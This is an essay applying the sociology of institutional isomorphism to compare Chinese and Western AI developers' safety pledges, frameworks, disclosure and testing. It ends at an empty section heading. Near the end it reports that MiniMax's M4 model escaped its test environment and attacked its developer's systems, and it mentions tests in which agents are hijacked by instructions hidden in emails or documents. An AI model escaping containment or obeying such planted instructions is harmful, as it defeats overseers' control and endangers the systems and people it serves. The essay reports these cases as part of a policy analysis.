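# Institutional Isomorphism and the Safety Practice of Chinese and Western AI Developers

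## What is institutional isomorphism, and what does it predict?

Institutional isomorphism is the process by which organisations in one field become alike as they seek legitimacy, whether or not this makes them more effective. Researchers have used the term, which comes from the sociology of organisations, to explain why schools, museums, hospitals and large companies often end up with the same departments, job titles and written policies, including some that do little to help their work. According to the theory, organisations become alike because states and other powerful bodies put pressure on them, because they copy others when they are uncertain, and because staff carry professional standards from one employer to the next.

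Companies that build large AI models, in China and in the West, are a newer case for studying institutional isomorphism. They all have to decide how to test a model, what to train it to refuse and how much to tell the public. We can ask how similar they have become and why, as sociologists first did about publishers and television stations.

### The question of 1983

Most organisation theorists of the 1970s wanted to explain why organisations differ. In *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983, reprinted in 2000), Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell, two young sociologists at Yale, asked instead why organisations are so similar. Both had studied industries that lost their variety. *Unlocking the “Iron Cage” of Corporate Conformity* (Harrison, 2024) recounts that DiMaggio had worked on New England's performance venues, which in the mid-nineteenth century staged both minstrel shows and Shakespeare readings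 and later divided into popular and elite houses. Powell had followed family-owned publishers as large corporations bought them and turned them into standard types.

The "iron cage" of the title is Max Weber's image for a life ruled by bureaucracy. Weber held that market competition and the modern state spread bureaucracy. DiMaggio and Powell argued that the state and the professions had since replaced the competitive marketplace as the force behind its spread. They also saw it as a paradox that, once a field has formed, managers who rationally try to change their organisations make them more alike.

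In this theory, a field consists of the producers, suppliers, customers, regulators, funders and professional bodies that together form one recognised area of activity. Wooten and Hoffman (2017), in *Organizational Fields*, define membership using the sociologist Richard Scott's test that members share a system of meaning and interact "more frequently and fatefully" with one another than with outsiders. The 1983 paper called the gradual formation of a field structuration and listed four signs of it: the organisations interact more, a pecking order and coalitions emerge among them, each has more information to deal with, and they become aware that they are in a common enterprise.

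An organisation has legitimacy when those who matter to it regard it as a proper organisation of its kind. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, had already argued that organisations gain legitimacy and improve their chances of survival by adopting the accepted practices of their day, whether or not those practices improve the work. For instance, once psychology had a theory of personnel selection and certified professionals to apply it, personnel departments appeared in all sorts of existing organisations. The textbook chapter *How Are Organizations Shaped by Broader Social-Political-Cultural Processes?* matches each of the three pressures to a different basis of legitimacy: coercion to being lawful, normative pressure to being morally right, and imitation to being recognisable to outsiders as a particular kind of organisation.

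The rival explanation is competitive isomorphism, in which organizations become alike through market selection rather than a concern for appearing proper. If one way of running a steel mill is cheapest, the mills that use it survive and the others close or convert, until all steel mills look the same.

The two kinds of likeness can look identical, but they develop differently. Pamela Tolbert and Lynne Zucker showed this in a study of American cities that adopted civil service reforms between 1880 and 1930. Wooten and Hoffman report that in the early years, a city's size and its share of foreign-born residents helped predict whether it would adopt the reforms, which suggests that cities adopted them to solve problems they actually had. Later, those characteristics no longer predicted adoption. Cities with no particular need for the reforms adopted them too, and Tolbert and Zucker concluded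 that the reforms had become a sign of a properly run city.

### Coercive, mimetic and normative pressure

Coercive pressure comes from organisations that another organisation depends on, above all the state, and from the expectations of the surrounding society. In the 1983 paper's examples, manufacturers install pollution controls to comply with environmental rules, and charities hire accountants to satisfy tax law. The pressure does not have to come from law. Boxenbaum and Jonsson (2017), in *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling*, mention funders that require certain accounting practices before they pay a grant, and buyers that require a certificate before they accept a supplier.

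Vague laws can also make organizations more alike, though less directly. Lauren Edelman studied American employers after Congress passed equal employment legislation that did not specify how employers should show compliance. Under pressure from the law, employers largely designed their own response and began to set up affirmative action offices as a visible sign of compliance. The government accepted these offices as evidence of compliance, and they spread.

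Mimetic pressure leads organisations to copy others when nobody is sure what works, even though no one forces them to. Managers who face a poorly understood technology or an unclear goal copy an organisation that seems successful. Beckert (2010), in *Institutional Isomorphism Revisited*, attributes this imitation to disorientation rather than conviction. He adds that copying also benefits managers if things go wrong, because they have only done what others would have done in their place. American cities copied New York's "zero tolerance" policing of the 1990s in this way, although nobody could establish that it had reduced crime.

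The 1983 paper's main example of copying is Japan in the late nineteenth century, whose government sent officials to study the courts, army and police of France, the navy and postal system of Britain, and American banking. This copying was partly coerced. Beckert, drawing on the same historical research by Eleanor Westney, notes that foreign states would recognize Japan as a sovereign equal only if it reformed its institutions. Some of the reformers also admired what they copied.

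Normative pressure comes from people who have had the same training, read the same journals and attend the same meetings. They tend to agree on the right way to do a job, and they take that view with them when they move. Employers strengthen the effect by hiring from the same few schools and promoting those who fit. The 1983 paper cites a study of Wisconsin school superintendents, who were so alike in background and outlook by the time they reached the post that their further careers looked close to random. Beckert describes a case in which normative pressure spread from one country to another. Before 1945, German industry ran largely on cartels. The American occupiers found a small group of economists, the Freiburg School, who favoured competition. The occupiers paid for their training and visits to the United States, and helped them into positions where they drafted German antitrust law.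 After the law passed in 1957, a professional community formed around it and later influenced European law.

Real cases mix the pressures. Harrison retells one that DiMaggio and Powell observed at WNET, New York's public television station. The Reagan administration had cut the government money the station relied on, and the station had reason not to upset its critics in Washington. Consultants then advised it to replace its many small, autonomous departments with a more top-down structure that would make it seem modern, and it came to look like any other broadcaster. Dependence on the state, uncertainty, and a profession of advisers who recommended the same few models to each client all contributed, though it is hard to say how much each did. Researchers have nonetheless focused mostly on one of the three, copying, as Mark Mizruchi and Lisa Fein pointed out in 1999.

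### What the theory predicts

The 1983 paper ends in twelve hypotheses, six about a single organisation and six about a whole field. In plain words:

- **Dependence.** The more an organisation depends on another, the more it will come to resemble it, and the effect is stronger if its resources come from few sources. A field that lives off one funder, or deals a great deal with the state, will be more uniform than one that does not.
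- **Uncertainty.** The less an organisation understands how its methods lead to results, the more it will model itself on others that seem successful.
- **Goal ambiguity.** The same holds for an organisation whose aims are unclear or in dispute. It cannot show that it has met its goals, so it settles for looking like those that people think have.
- **Professionalisation.** The more an organisation hires on academic credentials, and the more its managers take part in professional associations, the more it will resemble the rest of its field.

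Two more hypotheses are that members of a field become similar faster when there are few visible organizational models to choose from, and that they become more similar when the field is more structured.

These are statements about degree, so they ought to be testable. But Boxenbaum and Jonsson found that most of the research assumes that organisations in a field grow alike and then studies how a particular practice spread. Only a few studies test that assumption, and their results depend on what they measure. In American schools, researchers found more similarity at the higher levels of administration than at the lower ones, closer to the classroom. College textbooks were more alike in physics than in sociology. The programmes that American colleges offered became less alike as their field matured, which is the opposite of what the theory predicts.

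Anyone who claims that two sets of organisations have become isomorphic has to say in what respect they are alike, because the answer can depend on what is measured. Rachel Ashworth and her colleagues found that British public bodies had complied to a high degree with what was asked of them but had converged much less on a common practice. The original paper offers little guidance on which kind of similarity counts, since it refers only to a lessening of variance around "some central dimension". Boxenbaum and Jonsson conclude that after three decades of research it is still difficult to say how well the evidence supports the theory.

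### Decoupling

The results are scattered partly because organisations do not always do what their documents describe. Meyer and Rowan distinguished an organisation's formal structure (its offices, programmes, policies and stated goals) from its day-to-day work. They called the accepted beliefs about proper structure "rationalised myths". Such beliefs may well be true, but they are myths in the sense that organisations adopt the structure because everyone takes it for granted, without checking what it does for the work.

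The myth can conflict with the work, because an accepted procedure may be slow or useless in a particular organisation, or may contradict another accepted procedure. Managers can then drop the procedure and lose legitimacy, or follow it and lose efficiency. Meyer and Rowan described a third option, which is to keep the formal structure on paper but do the work differently. This gap between an organisation's formal policy and what it does is called decoupling.

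Decoupling depends on outsiders not looking too closely. Instead of inspecting the organisation, people assume that it does what its charts and policies describe, which Meyer and Rowan called a "logic of confidence and good faith". Boxenbaum and Jonsson infer that organisations which decouple will avoid scrutiny, or at least try to control it. We should therefore expect an organisation hiding a gap between its policies and its practice to be selective about who inspects it and what the inspector may publish, although organisations have innocent reasons for confidentiality too.

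Decoupling makes isomorphism harder to observe, because two organisations may have near-identical policies but behave quite differently, or have different policies but do much the same work. The finding about American schools fits this pattern, since outsiders look at administration rather than at the classrooms where the work happens.

### What the paper left out

Powell has been more open about the theory's gaps than many of the people who use it. In *The Iron Cage Revisited*, a 2023 lecture at the University of Bergen that reuses the paper's title, he showed a slide headed "Friendly Fire" on what he and DiMaggio would say if they had to review the paper today. He conceded that coercive isomorphism sounds a lot like resource dependence, the older idea that organisations yield to whoever controls what they need. The paper had no theory of how practices die out, although a new practice often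 has to displace an old one. It also left out people who campaign for a practice and bodies that set the agenda by bringing others together.

Powell's harder questions are about how isomorphism can produce difference. The paper treats the three pressures as if they all pushed the same way, and he asked what happens when they conflict, for example when two groups of professionals clash inside one organisation. The result may be a combination that resembles neither group's model. A practice established in one department can also block a different practice that head office wants everywhere. Powell spoke of "myriad ways" in which isomorphism leads to diversity that nobody intended. If every department of a firm conforms to its own profession, the firm's lawyers will resemble lawyers elsewhere and its engineers other engineers, but the firm as a whole may resemble no other because it has its own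 mix of professions.

Some of the one-sidedness came from readers. Wooten and Hoffman quote DiMaggio's 1995 complaint that people cited the paper for the claim that all organisations become alike, whatever their field. Readers had neglected the argument about networks, which its authors thought central. Later scholars also put some managerial choice back into the theory. Christine Oliver argued in 1991 that an organisation under institutional pressure can comply, compromise, avoid the demand, defy it or try to manipulate whoever is making it.

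Beckert did the most to repair the theory. He kept the three mechanisms but renamed coercion "power" and normative pressure "attraction". He added competition as a fourth and argued that each mechanism can produce difference as well as similarity, depending on the conditions.

| Mechanism | Produces likeness when | Produces difference when |
|---|---|---|
| Power (coercive) | a strong outside power imposes its model after the old one has lost credit | the power holder does not want likeness, or local institutions are too entrenched to shift |
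| Attraction (normative) | professionals in different countries share a view of the problem and its solution | national ways of thinking differ, or the foreign model fits badly with the institutions around it |
| Mimesis | people accept a successful model as legitimate | people reject the model as alien |
| Competition | firms sell much the same product and compete on cost | products differ and firms can specialise in a niche |

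His clearest example of power that doesn't make institutions more alike is colonial rule. Colonial powers could have reproduced their own political institutions abroad but chose not to, because that would have meant giving their subjects political rights. For mimesis, he cites German lawmakers in the early twentieth century who rejected a British-style estate tax as foreign, without arguing that it would fail to raise money.

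Most of Beckert's examples come from states and legal systems, and he admitted that his conditions are "relatively vague". They still improve on the original theory because an observer can look for them in advance. A theory that predicted only similarity would not easily explain why firms in two countries converge in some respects and stay different in others.

### The terms for AI developers

Applying the theory to AI requires four terms. A *frontier safety framework* is a developer's written policy linking tests for dangerous capabilities to safeguards and release decisions. Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy was an early example. "Frontier" refers to the most capable models at a given time. A *dangerous-capability test* measures whether a model could give real help with something like a biological weapon or a cyberattack. A model has *open weights* when its developer publishes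 the parameters for anyone to download, run and modify. The developer can then no longer withdraw the model or monitor its use. *Content-security duties* are Chinese legal duties to keep public AI services from producing unlawful content, including prohibited political and social content.

*Safety practice* means whatever a developer does to find and reduce harm from its models, including training methods, tests, release decisions and disclosure. In Meyer and Rowan's terms, a frontier safety framework is part of a developer's formal structure, and the tests that staff actually run in the week before a release are part of its day-to-day work.

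### Do AI developers meet the conditions?

The theory does not apply everywhere. In the same lecture Powell boiled the paper down to 75 words, and most of them are conditions. If competition is fierce and organisations live or die by performance, those in the same niche will grow alike for that reason, as the population ecologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman argued. Where such selection is weaker, organisations may still grow alike if they belong to a well-structured field and at least one of three other things is true: they answer to common sources of regulation, formal or informal; success in their line of work is ambiguous or unpredictable; or professions are actively establishing themselves there, or certifying people. The logical form is

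weak selection AND structured field AND (common regulation OR ambiguous success OR active professions).

Read literally, the condition on selection seems to exclude AI developers, because they compete hard for customers, staff and investment, and outsiders rank their models within days of release. If Powell's summary applied to each company as a whole, competitive isomorphism might be a sufficient explanation.

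But markets select on what buyers and investors can observe. Customers can compare prices and coding ability much more easily than they can find out whether a developer's test would catch a model that helps people make biological weapons. That harm is rare or has yet to happen, and until it does, a worthless test looks like a good one. Selection on that part of safety practice is probably weak, even if developers compete fiercely on everything else. Developers with rich investors or a large parent company can also survive years of losses, which weakens selection further.

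Competition can shape other parts of safety practice, because business customers notice when a model insults their clients, leaks their data or refuses harmless requests, and they can switch to another developer. If developers converge on these practices, competition is the simpler explanation, and an institutional explanation needs further evidence. Competition might also make developers diverge. By Beckert's reasoning, firms that can differentiate their products will look for niches, which could include a reputation for caution or open weights. All of this extends the theory by inference, because Powell stated his conditions for organisations rather than individual practices. The difficulty of specifying what is supposed to become alike is a good reason to apply them to one practice at a time.

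Of the three alternatives in Powell's summary, ambiguous success fits most easily. There is no agreed measure of how safe a model is, and a year without disaster may reflect good practice or good luck. The 1983 paper predicts copying in situations much like this one. Active professions fit in part, because AI safety researchers have their own conferences, journals and career paths, but no licence comparable to a doctor's. Whether common regulation fits depends on which developers are being compared. Two companies in Beijing share a regulator, but a company in Beijing and one in San Francisco share very little public authority.

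### One field or two?

That leaves the structured field, and here the theory's own definitions give different answers.

Scott's test of frequent and fateful interaction supports a fair case for two national fields. A developer in Hangzhou needs the goodwill of Chinese regulators, unlike one in San Francisco, and much of each developer's funding, staff and official contacts is domestic. Yet some of the most fateful decisions for Chinese developers have come from Washington, which has restricted exports of the advanced chips used to train large models since 2022. Chinese developers therefore depend partly on an outside power, and coercive pressure starts from that kind of dependence. However, the controls were meant to hold back Chinese computing power, and the United States does not offer chips under them in return for better safety tests. This looks more like Beckert's case of a power holder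 with no interest in similarity.

Chinese and Western developers do seem to share a sense of common enterprise, which suggests that they belong to one field. They read one another's papers, report scores on many of the same benchmarks and can download one another's open-weight models. Wooten and Hoffman write that since the late 1990s scholars have come to treat fields as forming around issues as well as around technologies or markets. This would make it easier to count the developers as one field, because members of an issue-based field may have quite different aims and be in open conflict. Such a field forms partly at "field-configuring events", such as conferences where interested parties meet and argue about what is at stake. The AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, which both the American and the Chinese governments attended, would qualify.

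The one study here that applies the concept directly to AI cannot settle the matter. For *Levers of Power in the Field of AI*, Mackenzie, Punj and colleagues (2025) sent questionnaires to twelve decision makers in universities, government, business and civil society, asking how they could influence their institutions. They define a field as all practices related to a given topic, so AI is a single field by definition. All twelve respondents were from North America or Europe. One, who works on policy at an AI research institute, named an international policy conference as a field-configuring event but also mentioned its "diplomatic/geopolitical tensions".

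Beckert takes a rule from Westney's book on Japan that may work better than counting fields: organisations within a society grow alike if the pulls inside it outweigh the pulls that cross its borders. The balance can differ for each practice. A published training method meets a strong pull across the border and little resistance at home, while a filter that a national regulator must inspect before a service opens meets a strong pull inside one country and almost none from outside. If the rule carries over from Meiji Japan to AI developers, which nobody quoted here has tested, Chinese and Western practice should be most alike in the methods that researchers share and least alike where the developer answers to a national authority. A Chinese developer whose model is subject to both pulls would face the situation Powell asked about, with its regulator and its researchers pulling in different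 directions.

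## How alike are Chinese and Western developers' safety practices?

Chinese and Western developers are much more alike in what they promise than in what they publish. Their public commitments share whole phrases. But as of June 2026, three of the best-known Chinese developers had still published no counterpart to American companies' frontier safety frameworks, and Chinese developers rarely publish safety results for particular models. Outsiders rely mostly on documents, so they have the most trouble comparing what the two groups do to their models before release. By December 2026, though, at least one Chinese developer had withheld some of a new model's capabilities from the public.

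Some parts of safety practice are harder to change than others, so it helps to compare them separately. A company can adopt a phrase quickly. Writing a framework takes staff time and may expose the company to awkward questions later, and holding back some of a model's abilities can make the product less attractive. If developers were alike only in the parts that are easy to change, we would suspect decoupling.

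"Western" mostly means American here, because most of the evidence concerns Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, xAI and Google DeepMind, which is based in London but belongs to an American company. The French company Mistral, the only European developer in the comparisons, complicates them.

### Vocabulary

Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, compared the language of 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, that they gathered in April 2024. These included regulations, technical standards, company white papers and the reports that developers publish with their models. Bilingual researchers read them line by line and tagged each relevant passage with the risk or governance method it discussed, which produced 430 quotations. They then graded the overlap on each topic as "strong" if most or all of the material agreed, "moderate"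 if there was some agreement with important differences, and "weak" if the two sides mostly understood or emphasised the topic differently.

The two countries overlapped more on risks than on governance methods. The overlap on risks was strong for unreliable systems and systems that leave users uninformed, and at least moderate for every other major category except privacy. On governance, both countries favoured using AI to improve safety and bringing outside parties together for consultation, but the overlap was weak on risk assessment, liability and information disclosure.

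Dangerous capabilities received a "moderate" because the Chinese and American approaches assess them differently. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under China's industry ministry, had a safety benchmark that tested models on hazardous chemicals. It classed the test under content security, in the same subcategory as gambling and pornography, and judged answers by what they contained. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI focused instead on how much a model would help a would-be weapon maker beyond what they could already find on the internet. A model that refuses to print a recipe but helps with each harmless-looking step of the laboratory work might pass the Chinese test but fail one based on the order's criterion.

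The study is better evidence about governments than about developers. Of the 189 American quotations, 161 came from the executive branch and only 22 from companies, in three documents. The Chinese side had 115 company quotations, from 13 documents. Siddiqui and colleagues also did not formally measure how consistently different readers would tag the same passage. Two of them graded each topic separately and discussed their disagreements.

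The American half is also out of date. The Trump administration rescinded the executive order that had supplied much of it, and Siddiqui and colleagues note that the administration avoids the word "safety". Chinese officials have been moving the other way. In 2024 the standards committee TC260 added chemical and biological weapons to a draft safety standard, then removed them from a later draft. But *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that the committee's non-binding AI Safety Governance Framework recognizes both weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control as risks. The framework's September 2025 update made preventing loss of control a governing principle. Judged by official vocabulary alone, the Chinese government might now seem more worried about losing control of AI than the American government.

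Chinese discussion of AI risk also covers some risks that American discussion mostly doesn't. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) quotes Chinese experts who worry that AI could help users produce material that would "incite the subversion of state power". This worry is easy to group with other AI risks in Chinese, which has one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security. A model that escapes its developer's control, a leak of customer data and a chatbot that criticises the Party can all be called *anquan* problems.

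### Public commitments

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, agreed to decide in advance which capabilities would be too dangerous and what they would do if a model developed one. Zhipu, a Beijing company now known as Z.ai, was the only Chinese developer of frontier models to sign, although the organisers had approached others.

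Seven months later, seventeen Chinese companies signed a domestic pledge, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments. The signatories included DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and, again, Zhipu. CAICT announced the pledge, and an industry alliance guided by the same ministry led the effort.

In *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, Singer (2025) of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, argued that the Seoul pledge directly inspired the Chinese one, and some of the wording is identical. Under both, companies promise to red-team their models (attack them in search of severe threats), to be open about what the models can and cannot do, and to set up an internal organisation responsible for security. They also promise to research the risks of large models and to use AI on global problems.

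He also saw it as part of a pattern in which Beijing often launches a homegrown version of an idea, in the Party's language, before joining the international one. For instance, it announced its Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before signing the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023. A Chinese pledge that resembled the Seoul pledge might therefore be a step towards joining it.

Singer acknowledges that the Chinese pledge has more detailed requirements than Seoul's for protecting data and critical infrastructure, and a line on open-source models, where Chinese companies compete especially well. It does not share Seoul's focus on red lines. He suggests that Beijing wanted to look welcoming to AI after its earlier crackdown on technology companies, and that red lines would have sent the wrong signal. This is a large omission, because the Chinese companies promised to look for danger,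 as the Seoul signatories had, but put much less weight on saying beforehand what they would do if they found it.

An update in July 2025, which five more Chinese companies signed, narrowed the gap with Seoul's concerns somewhat. It added a promise to examine more closely how people might misuse AI "in frontier fields", which Zhang and colleagues read as a possible reference to catastrophic misuse. However, this commits companies only to assessing a risk, which is weaker than promising to stop at a stated point.

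Alex Colville of the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and political language, thinks that Singer mistook shared words for shared concerns. His main evidence is a national standard for generative AI services that Chinese regulators released in spring 2025. Ten of the seventeen signatories contributed to it, and it had been in preparation since at least February 2024, so the companies knew about it when they signed the pledge. The standard lists 31 risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity. It also requires red-teaming, and one set of sample questions marketed as a supplement to the standard treats efforts to preserve Uyghur culture as a threat to national unity.

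To test this, Colville asked three Chinese models, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. The DeepSeek and Zhipu models named none and praised the government's work for ethnic minorities. Alibaba's model named some but also praised the government's work.

He shows convincingly that a Chinese developer's red-teaming will include political questions, but it may cover other risks too, and he grants that some of the 31 risks match international ones. The July 2025 promise about misuse in frontier fields is hard to read as a reference to political speech. Zhang and colleagues also mention a report that DeepSeek has tested its models for self-replication and hacking ability, though it has not published the results. Singer points to identical wording, which suggests strongly that the Chinese drafters drew on the Seoul text but is weak evidence that the signatories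 run the same tests. The likeliest reading of what both men report is that the Chinese companies adopted most of the form of the Western pledge and understood it to cover a wider set of worries, only some of which Western companies share.

The form of a safety practice may be enough to make a developer look responsible. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 30 AI products that carry out tasks with little supervision. One way for a product to qualify was to have a "significant" developer, and a developer could meet that test by having signed either the Seoul commitments or the Chinese ones, which the index treated as equivalent for this purpose.

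### Written frameworks

Companies find a frontier safety framework harder to copy than a pledge, and the two groups differed widely on frameworks. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, provides a good baseline in its *AI Safety Index* (2025), which uses evidence up to 8 November 2025. The *AI Safety Index* compared the frameworks of five American developers with the measures in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The institute found no published framework for the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud.

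The American frameworks were themselves alike mainly in outline. All five companies had issued their current versions between April and September 2025, and all five described tests and safeguards. They differed on who can stop a release:

- **Anthropic.** The chief executive and a designated safety officer decide, and the decision then goes to the board and to a trust that oversees the company.
- **OpenAI.** An advisory group makes recommendations, which the leadership can reject. A board committee can reverse the leadership's decision.
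- **Google DeepMind.** Internal councils review and approve the plan for responding when a model reaches an alert threshold.
- **Meta.** A leadership team decides, but the framework leaves its membership unclear.
- **xAI.** The framework names no oversight body, and it allows the expected benefits of a release to outweigh the risks that a particular benchmark has identified.

Only Anthropic and OpenAI required audits, and those audits concerned security. A researcher who checked only whether a company has a framework would record these five as identical, a mistake that Boxenbaum and Jonsson found in earlier research on isomorphism.

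The next edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) added Mistral and used evidence collected up to 3 June. Seven specialists graded the nine developers in six areas. The overall scores below use the American grade-point scale, where an A is 4 and an F is 0. The table shows the three areas most relevant to the comparison.

| Developer | Home | Overall score | Safety frameworks | Current harms | Information sharing |
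|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | 2.66 | B- | B- | B+ |
| OpenAI | US | 2.28 | C+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | US/UK | 2.01 | C | C | B- |
| Meta | US | 1.32 | C- | D- | D+ |
| Z.ai | China | 0.88 | D- | C- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.87 | D- | C- | D |
| xAI | US | 0.65 | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | China | 0.47 | F | D- | D- |
| Mistral | France | 0.33 | F | F | D- |

The five American-owned developers' grades average about 1.8 and the three Chinese developers' about 0.7. This gap is real, but the one between Anthropic and xAI is nearly twice as large. Mistral ranks below every Chinese company and, like them, had published no full framework. A developer's country is therefore a fair but unreliable guide to its grade. Two of the nine developers can share a legal system, an investor base and a pool of recruits and still be at opposite ends of the table.

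The scoring also favours Western developers. Its 37 indicators include participation in the G7's reporting process for AI developers, the EU's code of practice, the Seoul commitments and the institute's own survey. China is not a member of the G7, so a Chinese developer can lose marks for not joining bodies that its government had no part in creating. Some of the measured difference is therefore simply distance from the Western model. This matters less for the column on frameworks, where the institute looked at how companies identify, analyse, treat and govern risks, although the institute can more easily credit a process that a company has published.

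By the summer of 2026, several American frameworks had become fuller as deadlines approached under American and European laws. But the institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped their pledges to pause on their own if a model came close to a red line. Some now made a pause depend on what competitors did. These pledges had gone further beyond the Chinese commitments than any other part of the Western approach, so weakening or dropping them made the two groups a little more alike.

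Chinese developers have also started to publish safety policies. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a nonprofit, published a full framework in July 2025, but as an example for other developers to follow. *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026) reports that DeepSeek issued its own policy on systemic risk around the start of December 2026. So at least one of the three companies that had no public document in the November 2025 comparison now has one.

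Z.ai is the oddest case of the three. It signed the Seoul commitments, which include red lines, but two years later it still had no published framework. Yet according to the institute's 2025 comparison, Z.ai has a written policy of promptly telling a regulator if tests show that a model exceeds its "unacceptable-risk" threshold. A company can hardly have that policy without such a threshold. OpenAI, whose public framework is long and detailed, had no written requirement to notify any outside body in that situation. Z.ai may be a case of decoupling in reverse, with some internal procedure but no matching public policy, though outsiders can't check how much procedure there is.

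### Disclosure

Outsiders can at least count published test results. In *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models*, a 2026 article that relays a Reuters story, China Economic Review reports that the Californian research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026 by nine leading Chinese companies: Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun. The researchers could match a published safety result to 31 of these models, or 3.6%. Only nine of the results, covering 1.1% of all the models, were available at or before launch, so the other 22 came too late for anyone deciding whether to adopt the model on its first day. The researchers found no safety disclosure of any kind for 813 models. For the other 13, the company had presumably disclosed something, but no result that belonged to that model.

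These figures are low, but they may understate how much testing companies do. Some companies must have run tests and kept the results private, because since August 2023 Chinese rules have required a security assessment before a generative AI service that could influence public opinion opens to the public. The count also gives flagship models and minor variants the same weight, so a company that publishes ten sizes of one model and tests only the largest might score one out of ten. And it includes releases from as far back as 2021, when hardly anyone expected a safety report with a model.

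Most importantly, the published figures cover only Chinese companies. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral publish small variants too, and the size of any gap depends on how many of their releases would pass the same test. The 3.6% can't be used as evidence of a difference between China and the West until someone applies the same matching rule to Western releases over the same period.

A survey of 30 agents by Staufer and colleagues suggests that the Western figure would also disappoint. The researchers looked for public information on eight safety items for each agent and found none for 135 of the 240 entries. Only four of the 30 had a published safety evaluation of the agent itself, as distinct from its underlying model. Nearly all 30 ran on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini, so most of the missing information concerns products built on American models. The survey has the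 same limitation as the SemiAnalysis count, because the researchers read public material and did not test the products. They gave the developers four weeks to correct the entries, and only four developers sent substantive comments.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind received a B- or better in the institute's grades for information sharing. Every other company, including Meta and xAI, received a grade in the D range, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud received the same grade as xAI. These grades suggest that three American companies are unusually open compared with the rest of the industry in all three regions.

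Even so, some omissions by Chinese developers are striking. *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk* criticises DeepSeek for documenting no safety testing before it published the weights of its V3.2 model. When CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI models, assessed Z.ai's GLM-5.2, it noted that the company had reported no agent-security results of its own, so CAISI had to run those tests itself. They check whether an attacker can hijack an AI agent by hiding instructions in an email, a calendar event or a document that it reads.

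Other Chinese results are only partly public. In July 2025 CAICT released evaluations of 15 models: two from DeepSeek, nine from Alibaba's Qwen family and four from Zhipu. *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, in the newsletter ChinAI, lists one as "controllable" risk, three as low and nine as medium. Zhang and colleagues add that CAICT rated two as high risk. But CAICT anonymised most of the results, so customers may not be able to tell which two those were.

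This, together with Z.ai's policy of notifying only a regulator, suggests that Chinese and American developers differ in whom they tell as well as in how much they tell. A Chinese developer may have good reason to see the authorities as the proper audience for bad news about its model, while an American one has learned to publish a long report on launch day. This inference rests on a handful of cases, but it fits the weak overlap on information disclosure that Siddiqui and colleagues found in the 2024 documents.

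### Technical methods

On paper, Chinese and American developers use the same basic safety tools. Siddiqui and colleagues found voluntary red-teaming in both countries, and the technical reports for GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini all describe it. A 2023 Chinese standard calls for companies to simulate attackers with every level of access, from outsiders who see only the model's outputs to people with full control of its internals. Tencent's white papers discuss American model evaluations and ways to prevent model weights from leaking.

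The clearest difference in 2024 was in testing for dangerous capabilities. American developers had written these tests into their policies and reports. Baichuan, a Chinese start-up, published evaluations of its models' alignment and general ability but none of dangerous capabilities, and the closest Chinese equivalent was CAICT's test on hazardous chemicals. This had begun to change by 2025. CAICT evaluated the 15 models, which Zhang and colleagues describe as code-generating models, partly on how often non-professionals could get complete attack code from them. That is much closer to the American tests, which examine what a model enables someone to do. If the report about DeepSeek's private tests is right, at least one Chinese developer has been running tests of this kind too.

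Documents can show which methods a company names but not how hard it tries, so results are better evidence. The table's current harms column comes closest to showing results, because it draws partly on standard safety benchmarks that outsiders run on the models. This is also the Chinese companies' best area. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud received a C-, only a step below OpenAI and Google DeepMind and well above Meta and xAI. But the grade also covers privacy, watermarking, incident handling and military use, so a company could earn it in several ways.

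Developers can also use the same name for very different practices. The 2025 Chinese standard, for instance, requires developers to filter their training data, largely to keep prohibited content out of a model's answers. If a survey asked companies whether they filter training data for safety, a company that removed political topics and one that removed hacking guides would both answer "yes". Colville's objection to the word "safety" therefore applies to the names of techniques too. Surveys can avoid this problem by asking what each company removed.

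The M4 model from MiniMax, a Shanghai company, is a more concrete case. Ma reported in December 2026 that MiniMax had held back some of the model's capabilities from the public version. MiniMax disclosed that in testing M4 had broken modern encryption schemes that nobody was publicly known to have broken. M4 had also found serious unknown flaws in widely used software and chained vulnerabilities together to escape its test environment and attack the company's own systems, after which MiniMax strengthened its defences. MiniMax is on SemiAnalysis's list and published these dangerous-capability results with a new flagship model, but too late for a count that ended in September. The findings are MiniMax's own, and Ma's article appeared in the *Global Times*, a state-run newspaper that presents the trend as proof of Chinese companies' sense of responsibility. However, a company with something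 to sell has little obvious reason to invent an attack on its own systems.

Anthropic had done something similar earlier in the year with Mythos, which could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser. The company restricted access to it and released a safeguarded successor to the public in June. At least one leading developer in each country has now used restricted release for much the same kind of capability. MiniMax will provide what it held back only to a limited set of approved research institutions inside China.

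## How much of the likeness comes from state pressure?

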